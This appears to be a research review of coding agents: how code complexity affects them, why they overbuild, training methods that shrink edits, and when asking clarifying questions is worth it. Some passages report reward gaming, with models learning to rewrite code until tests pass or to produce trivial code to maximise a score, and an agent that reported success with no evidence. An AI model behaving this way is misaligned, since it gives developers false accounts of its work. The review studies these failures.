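If complicated code made agents fail, unnecessary complexity would be a problem even for a team that never read its own code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested part of this at Lund University and CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis software. They used CodeScene's CodeHealth score, which estimates how hard code is for people to understand on a scale from 1 to 10, and counted code scoring 9 or more as healthy. They asked models to tidy 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests without changing the programs' behavior, then ran each program's tests.

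| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five medium-sized models tested, including the first two in the table, broke unhealthy code significantly more often than healthy code. The difference wasn't significant for Sonnet and Claude Code, but each handled only 1,000 programs, so the study could have missed a small effect. Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because it made cautious changes, mostly renaming variables and fixing formatting, which are less likely to break code.

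Contest programs of 60 to 120 lines are very different from a real codebase. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used full repositories. They made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories, with the same behaviour, architecture and dependencies but very different numbers of coding-rule violations. One repository had 94 violations in its clean version and 2,825 in its messy one. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

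The messy code didn't change the pass rate. On clean code the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, so the finding that messy code didn't lower the pass rate is not in their employer's interest.

Neither experiment tests over-engineering, though. An unnecessary job queue for uploads can have short functions, clear names and no rule violations, and Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately kept the architecture the same in both versions. An unnecessary system might still slow down an agent that copes with messy code, even if the system itself is tidy.

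### The case that complexity is now cheap

Much of the traditional case against complexity depends on how slowly people read code. A developer who inherits the upload queue may need an afternoon to understand it. An agent can read it in seconds, explain it, and replace it with a loop if the team changes its mind. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes the expectation that AI will increasingly maintain code for developers, and that automated refactoring, reviews and tests will reduce technical debt, the future work that poor design creates. If that happens, an agent that builds too much would do little lasting harm.

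*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) supports this with an economic argument. A shortcut saves the extra effort of building a robust version, and that saving shrinks when all code takes little effort to produce. If an agent needs ten minutes to build the queue and two to build the loop, the loop saves eight minutes, and losing a single inspection record could easily outweigh that. On this view, agents should build the robust version more often than people used to.

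Some evidence suggests that working agent code is no harder for agents to build on than developers' code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. When its own code had passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, the agent did about as well as it did on the developers' code (+2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1). But half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and the typical developer change was 17 lines, which leaves little room for an oversized design to build up.

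*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) similarly found that agents' patches in popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. At that rate, an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same task would still create twice as much follow-up work. The agents may also have received easier, better-specified tasks.

The age of the evidence favours the case that extra complexity is costly. The Cursor study, METR's review, the CodeScene experiment and the 0.94 paper all used tools or models from 2025 or earlier. Trivedi and Schmitt used Sonnet 4.6, which is newer but still predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both used in the removal study. One of the two models in Pan and colleagues' October 2026 paper was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newer experiments report milder effects from the code itself, but they measure different things from the older ones, so they can't show that the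 cost has fallen.

### What stays expensive

Someone still has to decide whether to accept the code. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) notes that if an agent can produce ten plausible patches an hour, human review limits progress. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that Copilot's patches already take several human reviews each. An agent's explanation can speed up a review, but the reviewer has to trust the explanation or check it against the code.

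A team could also have agents review the code, and pay for tokens instead of developers' time. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 agent-written pull requests, found in an exploratory analysis that agents took more turns and read more text when reviewing unhealthy code, but didn't make more comments. The extra tokens may be worth paying for, since they usually cost less than a developer's time.

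Behaviour that nobody asked for is harder to deal with. In the removal study, most of the code that the tests didn't need still changed what the program did. Users can come to depend on such changes. After a year, the upload queue's database table may hold files that exist nowhere else, and the support team may tell customers that failed uploads will go through when the queue retries them overnight. An agent can rewrite the queue in minutes, but it can't tell from the code that anyone relies on those retries.

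*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* defines cognitive debt as the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software, and intent debt as the lack of a record of why the software is the way it is. It argues that AI produces code faster than teams can build the understanding they need to change it safely. This seems the strongest reply to the claim that agents make complexity easy to handle, because better code-reading doesn't help when the missing fact was never in the code. If the agent that built the queue never asked whether uploads had to survive a restart, the agent that wants to remove it has to ask, and by then customers' files could be lost if the answer is wrong.

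Mistakes also carry over from one task to the next. Pan and colleagues compared 1,996 later tasks and found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer when they started from their own earlier changes. The gap was 14 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from such code ended with every test passing. In one case, an agent split text into lines incorrectly, reused the faulty code in the next task and failed that too. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

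The agents never saw the tests they were failing, so they had little reason to recheck earlier code. Pan and colleagues attribute the harm to these inherited errors and found no sign that complexity added to it. However, adding behaviour nobody requested gives an agent more chances to make such errors, and often no test will catch them.

Agents should therefore probably accept slightly more complexity when it is easy to delete. If an agent writes a somewhat elaborate retry loop that stores nothing and has good tests, a later agent can simplify it with almost no effort. The queue is harder to remove because it stores data and adds a dependency. When code is easy to write, it is also easier to wait and add the queue later.

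## Why agents overbuild and what reduces it

Before running their removal study, Goel and colleagues predicted that at least 40% of the unneeded material in agents' patches would be left over from debugging. They planned to treat a share below 15% as evidence that training was the cause. The overall share was 26%, but nearly all of that was tests that agents had written before the fix. Hardly any of the unneeded code came from debugging, so the more likely cause is how training shapes the solutions that models write.

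Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with just one thing changed, so most experiments on the causes of overbuilding use small open models, and several popular explanations have not been tested directly.

### Suspected causes

The best-tested explanation for overbuilding is that training rewards only working code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard reward for coding agents depends only on whether every test passes. A ten-line patch and a 200-line patch therefore get the same reward if both pass.

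In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train small models to repair short programs. In Verilog, a language for designing chips, the larger model's pass rate rose from 57% to 68%. But the share of its repairs that passed and were also no bigger than the reference fix fell from 37% to 8%. The model had learned to rewrite programs until something worked, without locating the bug. It's reasonable to guess that frontier agents do the same, but this experiment doesn't show it.

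The idea that models overbuild because people reward thorough-looking work is still conjecture. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites research on training from human feedback in which longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in scores. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Kadam notes that nobody has directly studied how either effect influences code quality. In two small studies, people shown pairs of working patches mostly preferred the smaller edit, but the questions drew their attention to unnecessary changes. People skimming answers to rate them might choose differently.

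Training data is another possible cause that hasn't been tested. Public code includes many general-purpose libraries, which have to handle unpredictable input, so a model that imitates them might add checks and options even where they aren't needed. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two model judges found overly defensive code in 20–30% of the working patches that were longer than the developer's. But a model might also learn to add such checks because it is rewarded for passing hidden tests and the checks occasionally help, so this finding doesn't show whether the training data or the reward is responsible.

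Reasoning effort has no consistent effect on over-editing. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu et al.) compared models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made most models' edits slightly smaller, but GPT-5.5 added more branching and nesting. But effort can change how ambitious an agent is. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve how AI models learn, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. Those deeper changes helped in that benchmark, so they weren't over-engineering, though the same ambition might be unwelcome in a bug fix.

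Systems that revise their patches overbuild more than systems that don't, but revision itself seems to explain little of the gap. Luo and colleagues found that patches from systems that revise exceeded the developers' changes by 406% on average, compared with 96% for systems that don't. The systems differ in many other ways, and they treat the result as an association. Within individual runs, Goel and colleagues found that 29% of the code pieces written during revisions were unneeded, compared with 25% in first fixes.

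### Bugs with a known smallest fix

The smallest fix for a bug in a real project is often debatable. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking working code themselves. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with reference solutions and tests, and made one or two small changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=` or inverting a condition. They kept a function only if the changes made it fail its tests. Reversing the changes gives a fix of known size, and no fix touches more than two lines.

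They measured size in Python tokens, which are names, numbers, operators and punctuation. The distance $d$ between two versions of a function is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If $C$ is the broken function, $G$ the known fix and $M$ the model's repair, the excess is

$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C).$$

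Suppose a function should try an upload three times, but the injected bug allows only two attempts:

```python
for attempt in range(2):
    if upload(file):
        return True
return False
```

This function has 18 tokens, ignoring line breaks and indentation. The known fix replaces the 2 with a 3, a distance of 1/18, or 0.06. If the model makes that change and also adds `if file is None: return False` above the loop, the repair has seven more tokens. It is then 25 tokens long and differs from the original by eight, so its distance is 8/25, or 0.32, and its excess is about 0.26. The same guard in a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, would produce an excess of only 0.06, so the measure penalizes additions to very short functions much more heavily.

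The measure of excess agreed well with human judgement. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with less excess in 95% of cases. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, about four in five of those with a clear verdict contained unnecessary edits, and the rest of those were legitimate alternative fixes.

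### What one sentence changes

Each model first received a request to fix the function. In a separate run, it received the same request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess | Passed, with the clause | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.13 | 88.0% | 0.08 |
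| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 83.5% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |
| Average of 50 model settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The clause reduced excess in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40. It also cut the added cognitive complexity by 27% on average. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that much of the over-editing was default behavior that an instruction could change. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model interprets the plain request as a call for robust code, and that adding the clause leads it to treat the existing code as something to preserve.

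The largest repairs support that reading. Five models produced 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Of these, 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing code. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one repair, GPT-5.5 changed a program's output from one record per line to a single JSON array.

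Stricter wording can cut edits further. With Qwen3-14B, the clause reduced excess from 0.123 to 0.074, while a limit of three edited lines reduced it to 0.024. The limit produced about one percentage point fewer correct repairs than the gentler clause. That loss is small when every bug can be fixed in one or two lines, but a three-line limit would rule out many fixes in a real project.

### Training the preference into the model

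Zhu and colleagues also tried to make small edits the default, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 broken programs. They compared four methods:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the known fixes
- fine-tuning on the smallest working repairs among the model's own attempts
- preference training, which teaches it to favour its smallest working repair over its largest
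- reinforcement learning, with a reward for both correctness and small edits.

Each version was tested on 20 kinds of bug it hadn't been trained on, and on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark where the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.01 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.11 | 25.7% |
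| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.09 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.05 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest edits, but mostly because the model memorised its training data. The model fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but fewer than half of other bugs, and the training badly damaged its general ability. Reinforcement learning produced much smaller edits than preference training, with nearly the best pass rate and no loss of general ability.

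Training only a small set of add-on weights, with the original model unchanged, worked almost as well. This suggests that the model could already make small edits and training only had to make it do so more often. The effect carried over to real Java bugs, where the average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35, but the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

### When the reward favours patches that are too small

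In that experiment, a repair that passed its tests received a reward of $0.1 - E$, where $E$ is the excess, and one that failed received −0.2. In the upload example, the one-token fix would receive 0.1, while the version with the extra guard would receive −0.16, only slightly more than a failed repair. If the guard also rejected an empty filename, with `or file == ""`, the excess would rise to 0.36 and the reward would fall to −0.26, which is lower than the reward for failing. Zhu and colleagues point out that this happens to a working repair whenever its excess is above 0.3.

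The setup hides most of the danger of penalizing edit size, because every bug has a tiny fix and $E$ subtracts the size of that fix. Even a reward based only on edit size led to a pass rate of 77.5%. Many real bugs need bigger repairs, and if nobody knows the smallest fix, its size can't be subtracted, so the penalty also applies to code that the repair needs.

Suppose a proper repair changes 40% of a function and passes the tests 90% of the time, while a quick patch changes 5% and passes 60% of the time. In training, a fix that passes gets a reward of 1, minus the share of code changed multiplied by a weight. A fix that fails gets 0. With a weight of 0.25, the average reward is 0.81 for the proper repair and 0.59 for the quick patch. With a weight of 1, it is 0.54 for the proper repair and 0.57 for the quick patch, so training would favour the quick patch even though it fails four times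 as often.

Ke and colleagues designed their reward to reduce this risk. For each bug, the model writes a group of repairs. If too few pass, the reward ignores edit size, so the model first has to learn to fix that bug. Once enough pass, each correct repair loses some reward depending on how its size compares with the other correct ones. In their main experiment, this penalty can't exceed 0.05 out of 1, so a correct repair always scores far above a wrong one.

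With this reward, the larger model passed 68.7% of its Verilog attempts, about the same as with the correctness-only reward. But the share of attempts that were both correct and no bigger than the reference fix rose from 8.5% to 68.1%. In Python, raising the maximum penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and also reduced the share of correct, minimal repairs. Kadam reports an extreme version of this problem, in which models trained to optimise a single automated quality score learned to produce trivial code.

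### Changing the model or shortening its patches

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts and a way to test them. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed ordinary fine-tuning instead. They lined up the broken and fixed versions of 1,535 programs and gave double weight to the tokens both versions shared, so that the model learned to copy those parts. They also trained on smaller edits before larger ones.

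With DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on real Java bugs, the average edit in a working patch shrank from 143 characters to 81, and the pass rate rose from 5.8% to 10.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced edits to 94 characters but hardly changed the pass rate. Too much weight on copying made results worse here as well. When Yang and colleagues doubled the weight again, the pass rate dropped to 8.2% and the average edit grew to 107 characters.

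Luo and colleagues didn't change the coding agent. They trained a second model, based on Qwen 3.5 27B, to shorten finished patches. It receives the bug report, the relevant code and the patch, then writes a more concise version. To create most of the training examples, they had another model inflate concise developer patches and used the original patches as the correct answers. They tested the trained model on the output of four agent systems, with 500 tasks for each.

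| Method | Tested on | Correctness | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Java bugs | 5.8% → 10.1% | 143 → 81 characters |
| Ke and colleagues | Verilog programs | 57.4% → 68.7% | Correct and minimal: 36.7% → 68.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | Whole Python repositories | 65.0% → 66.4% | +242% → +4% against developers |

The three methods were tested on different tasks with different measures, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. Luo and colleagues did run Ke and colleagues' method on repository tasks, where it resolved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than the agent systems. But the method had to write each patch from scratch with a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what edit-aware training would do for a frontier agent.

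The small net gain from Luo and colleagues' refiner came from repairing 121 failing patches while breaking 93 working ones. Keeping the original patch whenever the shorter one failed the benchmark's tests prevented the losses, but developers rarely have such complete tests for a new request. As with the pruning methods discussed earlier, a shorter patch may also drop something useful that no test covers.

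Training only on examples of shortening made the refiner cut too much. Its edits reduced the average number of working patches per system from 325 to 276. Further training, which contrasted developers' patches with the refiner's own attempts, raised the average to 332.

### Why instructions seem to fail across repositories

Luo and colleagues also found that systems explicitly told to keep changes small exceeded the developers' changes by 209%, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. This seems to contradict the result from single functions, where one clause cut excess by a third.

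The two comparisons measure different things. Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same task with and without the clause, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems built on different models. A company might add such an instruction because its agent writes too much. Systems whose prompts only implied that changes should be small exceeded the developers by just 50%, which also suggests that something other than the wording is responsible.

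They also count different things. Test files and documentation make up most of the extra edits on the repository benchmark Luo and colleagues used, but a model repairing one function has none to add. An instruction to preserve existing code doesn't clearly forbid a new test file, so an agent could follow that instruction when editing existing code and still submit a much larger patch than the developer did.

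Even so, asking for smaller changes doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues' small model made slightly larger edits on average when asked for a minimal change. Ke and colleagues found that a similar request made GPT-4's Verilog repairs much smaller but lowered its pass rate from 70% to 56%. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten finished patches for repository tasks, the patches got shorter, but each system lost between 29 and 44 resolved tasks.

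A general request for better code helps even less. In Kadam's own experiments, quality instructions left complexity almost unchanged and increased warnings from code checkers. A specific instruction to preserve existing code therefore seems worth including, but it needs a proper evaluation on repositories that compares the same agent with and without the instruction and counts tests separately from code.

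### Small edits and good designs

These methods mainly teach models to change less code, which is only part of knowing how much to build. Zhu and colleagues deliberately excluded new features and redesigns, where a large change may be right. Luo and colleagues trained their refiner on some patches that it should leave alone, but on none where the right answer was a larger patch.

A penalty on edit size doesn't stop an agent from putting a small patch in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes 12 benchmark tasks that no agent solved, although each needed at most ten changes in one file. The agents found the right file and wrote plausible fixes, but treated the symptom and did not fix the cause, which was in another layer of the program.

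For the upload request, any of these methods would probably push an agent towards the ten-line loop, even if uploads must survive a restart. A reward could account for this by comparing each patch with what the developer built, so a queue would count as the right size whenever the developer wanted one. But if neither the request nor the code shows whether uploads must survive a restart, the model can't determine which solution is right. It would learn to assume the more common case unless it could ask.

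## When a question is worth asking

Asking can supply the missing fact, but it takes some of the developer's time, and the reply may not settle anything. Before asking, an agent should weigh these drawbacks against the harm a wrong guess could do.

Both losses can be measured in hours of people's time. Suppose an unneeded upload queue takes the team 3 hours to review, maintain and eventually remove, while a retry loop that should have been a queue leads to 2 hours of complaints and rework. After reading the code, the agent estimates a 0.8 chance that brief retries are enough. On average, building the loop then loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 hours and building the queue loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 hours, so the loop is the better guess.

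If the agent asks, the interruption costs $c$ hours whatever happens. With probability $a$ the answer is usable, and the agent builds the right version. Otherwise it goes back to its best guess, whose expected loss is $L$. Asking therefore costs $c + (1-a)L$ on average and guessing costs $L$, so a question is worth asking when

$$a \times L > c.$$

The loss $L$ includes lost data, trouble for customers and the effort of rewriting code. The chance $a$ depends on whether the person knows the answer and replies in time, and whether the agent understands the reply. The downside $c$ of asking includes the time the developer needs to get back into other work and any delay while the agent waits.

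If the question costs 0.1 hours (six minutes) and the developer is sure to answer, asking saves 0.3 hours on average. It still pays as long as the developer gives a usable answer more than a quarter of the time. Other estimates lead to different decisions:

| Chance the loop is enough | Cost of a wrong loop | Best guess | Expected loss | Is a 0.1-hour question worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 hours | Loop | 0.4 | Yes |
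| 0.97 | 2 hours | Loop | 0.06 | No, build the loop and state the assumption |
| 0.97 | 40 hours | Loop | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 40 hours | Queue | 2.4 | Yes |

The 40 hours could be the value of inspection records that an engineer can't collect again. With that much at stake, the agent should ask even when it is 97% sure. In the last row, an agent that can't reach anyone should build the queue, even though the loop is four times as likely to be enough. Always choosing the most likely reading of a request is a mistake when one error does much more harm than the other.

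Stating the assumption works like a question that comes after the code and takes less time. Suppose the developer needs 0.01 hours to read the statement, and a wrong loop caught at that point wastes 0.5 hours instead of 2. In the first row of the table, the average time lost is then 0.11 hours if the agent builds the loop with a statement and the developer always reads it. Asking first loses 0.14 hours if nine in ten answers are usable. But if the developer reads only half of the statements, the average loss from building rises to about 0.26 hours, and asking is better. The two averages are equal when the developer reads about nine in ten statements.

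### Why a fixed confidence level isn't enough

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). The general version also covers answers that only narrow the options. An agent using it finds the best expected result after each possible answer, averages these results weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the best result it can expect without asking. The difference is what the question is worth before accounting for the burden of asking.

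The simpler policy of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a set level, such as 90%, would get either the second or the third row of the table wrong, whatever the level. The agent is equally confident in both rows, but only one of the questions is worth asking.

Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 point, diagnosing the right disease was worth 10, and each question carried the same penalty. Their agent estimated the value of each question before asking it. In the medical version, it kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best of the simpler policies in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those policies for each condition.

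The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty in one set of tests, the agent scored −0.96. It would have scored 0 by never asking, so it was still asking too often. None of the tasks involved coding, and the researchers told the agent what a right answer was worth, which a coding agent usually also has to estimate.

### Additions that are hard to undo

When an agent is inclined to add something, the expected loss is roughly the chance that nobody wanted it multiplied by the time needed to remove it. Removal time varies far more than that chance. The table below uses illustrative removal times and assumes that a question takes 0.1 hours and has an 80% chance of getting a usable answer. The last column gives the chance of being wrong above which a question is worth asking.

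| Addition | What stays behind if nobody wanted it | Cost to undo | Ask if the chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private helper function | Nothing outside the module that calls it | 0.2 hours | 63% |
| New dependency | Code written around the package, plus its updates and security fixes | 2 hours | 6% |
| Public interface | Other people's programs that call it, which the team can't edit | 10 hours | 1.3% |
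| Database change that rewrites or deletes data | Data that restoring the old code won't bring back | 40 hours | 0.3% |
| New service | Something to deploy, monitor and pay for, often with data of its own | 15 hours | 0.8% |

The hours, and therefore the percentages, would differ for every project, but the gap between the first row and the others is so large that most reasonable estimates would lead to the same decisions. An agent should almost never ask about a private helper, but it should nearly always ask before deleting data or adding a service, unless the request clearly calls for that change.

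The number of lines in an edit is a poor guide to whether an agent should ask first. A 300-line private parser may take 15 minutes to remove, so a 30% chance that it is unwanted gives an expected loss of 0.075 hours. Dropping a database column takes one line, but if there is a 2% chance that someone needs the data, and recreating it would take 40 hours, the expected loss is 0.8 hours. The penalties on edit size in the previous section would discourage an agent from writing the parser but barely discourage it from dropping the column.

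Changes in the same category can also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Adding an empty column is much easier to undo than dropping one that contains data, and a public function is easy to rename until someone outside the team starts using it. A dependency that one file uses is a smaller commitment than a framework that determines how the whole application works.

An agent can often use this to avoid having to ask. It can keep a new function private until something outside the module needs it, or write a database change and leave it for someone to run. For the uploads, it can put the loop inside the existing upload function, so that a queue could later replace it without changes to the rest of the program. Each of these makes a mistake less serious, and if the mistake would be minor enough, the agent doesn't need to ask. This doesn't work for the inspection records, because replacing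 the loop next month won't recover files that engineers lose this month.

### Asking before work depends on the answer

An answer is also worth less once the agent has acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit. If $V(0)$ is the value of the answer at the start and $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing fact, then

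$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

This treats every action that depends on the guess as permanent. If half of the agent's work so far depends on the guess, at most half of the answer's original value remains.

Researchers removed a fact from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points while an agent worked. In one set of tool-using tasks, agents that were never told the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal after 10% of the expected steps raised this to 78%. Supplying it after 30% of the steps raised it to only 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped. Timing made less difference when the missing fact was a data source. The success rate was 46% when agents received it early, 36% when they received it halfway through, and 33% when they never received it.

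Delay seems to matter less in coding tasks, at least for some kinds of information. In code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, such as a rule or a threshold, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they received it after 10% of the steps, 68% when they received it after 90%, and 56% when they never received it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that late clarification of any type is worse than none. Late information probably still helps here because an agent can rewrite its patch until it submits it. The study had only 18 code-repair variants, though, so these figures are rough.

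The sensible time to ask is after the agent has read the relevant code but before it builds anything that depends on the answer, because the repository may already contain that answer. An agent can search the upload module in seconds and might find that the application already has a job queue, which would make the queue version much less work and could make the question unnecessary.

On large projects, an agent may not get a second chance to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then had to build the software without further help. A task counted as passed only if the software met every acceptance test.

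| Model | No answers | Client's answers | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These gains are so large partly because an agent that has to guess several requirements is likely to get at least one wrong. The tasks have about five key requirements each, and an agent that guesses each one correctly with probability 0.8 gets all five right only about a third of the time. The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect, since some of the missing facts were details the tests relied on, such as how to start the program, where a real client might accept any reasonable choice. The agents also had instructions to ask, so the result measures how much answers help, not whether agents realise they need them.

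### How sure the agent really is

The calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities, and an agent's own confidence is a poor source for them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked a reviewer based on the same model how likely each patch was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
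|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models may judge themselves better. An agent that was similarly overconfident about the uploads might put the chance that a loop was enough at 0.97 when it was really 0.8. It would then estimate the loss at 0.06 hours instead of 0.4 and wouldn't ask.

Lowering every estimate doesn't solve the problem. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates against actual results made them accurate on average, cutting the typical error from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank patches, and that ranking was little better than chance. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, the reviewer rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents' confidence also tended to fall as they worked, but by about as much on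 tasks they solved as on tasks they failed.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) examined an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software, and offered an explanation for the overconfidence. The agent nearly always reported success, even when it had decided, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge. Code that fails to run produces an error message, but code that runs and does the wrong thing for the business usually doesn't. Training on tests and error messages may therefore teach a model to treat a task as finished once its code runs without errors.

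These estimates also mix up two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure what the developer wants or unsure whether it can do the work, and asking the developer helps only with the first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the two separately. To test the first, it removes details such as a product's colour from half of a set of shopping and household tasks, then checks whether the agent asks about those tasks and not the others.

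### When sampled programs disagree

Another way to estimate doubt is to have the model write several programs for the same request and compare what they do. If they behave differently, the request may be unclear, but *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the programs may simply have bugs. The paper tests ClarifyGPT, an existing method of this kind, on a benchmark that lists the questions each task calls for. With GPT-5-mini, ClarifyGPT asked 37% of the listed questions, but only 14% of the questions it asked were on the list.

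CONTRA starts from the question instead:

1. The model lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour, and those the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on at least seven inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups give different results.

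Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a single bug will look like an ambiguity. Plain sampling can miss an ambiguity when the model makes the same unstated assumption every time, because all of its programs will agree and the request will look clear. CONTRA detects these cases by making the model write programs for the alternative too.

When GPT-5.5 was only told to ask when necessary, it asked 15% of the listed questions, and 59% of the questions it asked were on the list. With CONTRA, it asked 37% of the listed questions, and the share of its questions that were on the list fell to 50%. Averaged over four models, CONTRA found 38% of the listed questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were on the list. This is a clear improvement over the alternatives, but CONTRA still misses most of the questions worth asking.

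The check can also reject a good question. With GPT-5-mini, removing the check raised the share of listed questions the agent asked from 35% to 39%, though more of its questions were unnecessary. In the upload example, programs that assume a loop and programs that assume a queue would give the same results on ordinary inputs. They would differ only if the application closed between attempts, and a test that just feeds values into a function wouldn't cover that. Even when the check finds a difference, it doesn't measure how much the difference matters, so a question about date formats passes just as a question about losing files does.

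### Questions that people can answer

An agent can ask about the right fact and still learn nothing because the person doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts hurt coding agents most and which users can supply. They had GPT-5 rewrite real GitHub issues with some of the information left out, then gave 700 of the shortened issues to an agent in OpenHands. Its success rate fell from 43.8% on the full issues to 23.7% on the shortened ones.

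Information about the error, such as the message or the record of where the program crashed, had the strongest link with success. Details of how to implement the fix came next, ahead of the behaviour the user expected. This order is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it comes from a benchmark of mostly bug reports. When the request is for a new feature, there is no error message to share, and the expected behaviour probably matters more.

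To judge whether users could answer a question, they checked whether the original issue contained the answer. The answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run:

| Answerable | Hard to answer |
|---|---|
| Can you share the stack trace? | What order does the middleware run in? |
| Which Python version are you using? | What is the best version? |
| Can you provide a 10-line script that shows the problem? | Can you describe your whole architecture? |
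| What happens when you run the tests? | What would happen if you refactored this? |

An agent working on the uploads could ask whether a file should still arrive if someone closes the application before the upload finishes. The answer is enough for the agent to choose between the loop and the queue. Many people who use the application every day could probably answer this question, but they couldn't answer if the agent asked whether failed transfers need durable persistence.

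Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Success levelled off as the number grew, and a smaller share of the questions had answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for the coding agent. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about the kinds of information most closely linked to success.

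| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

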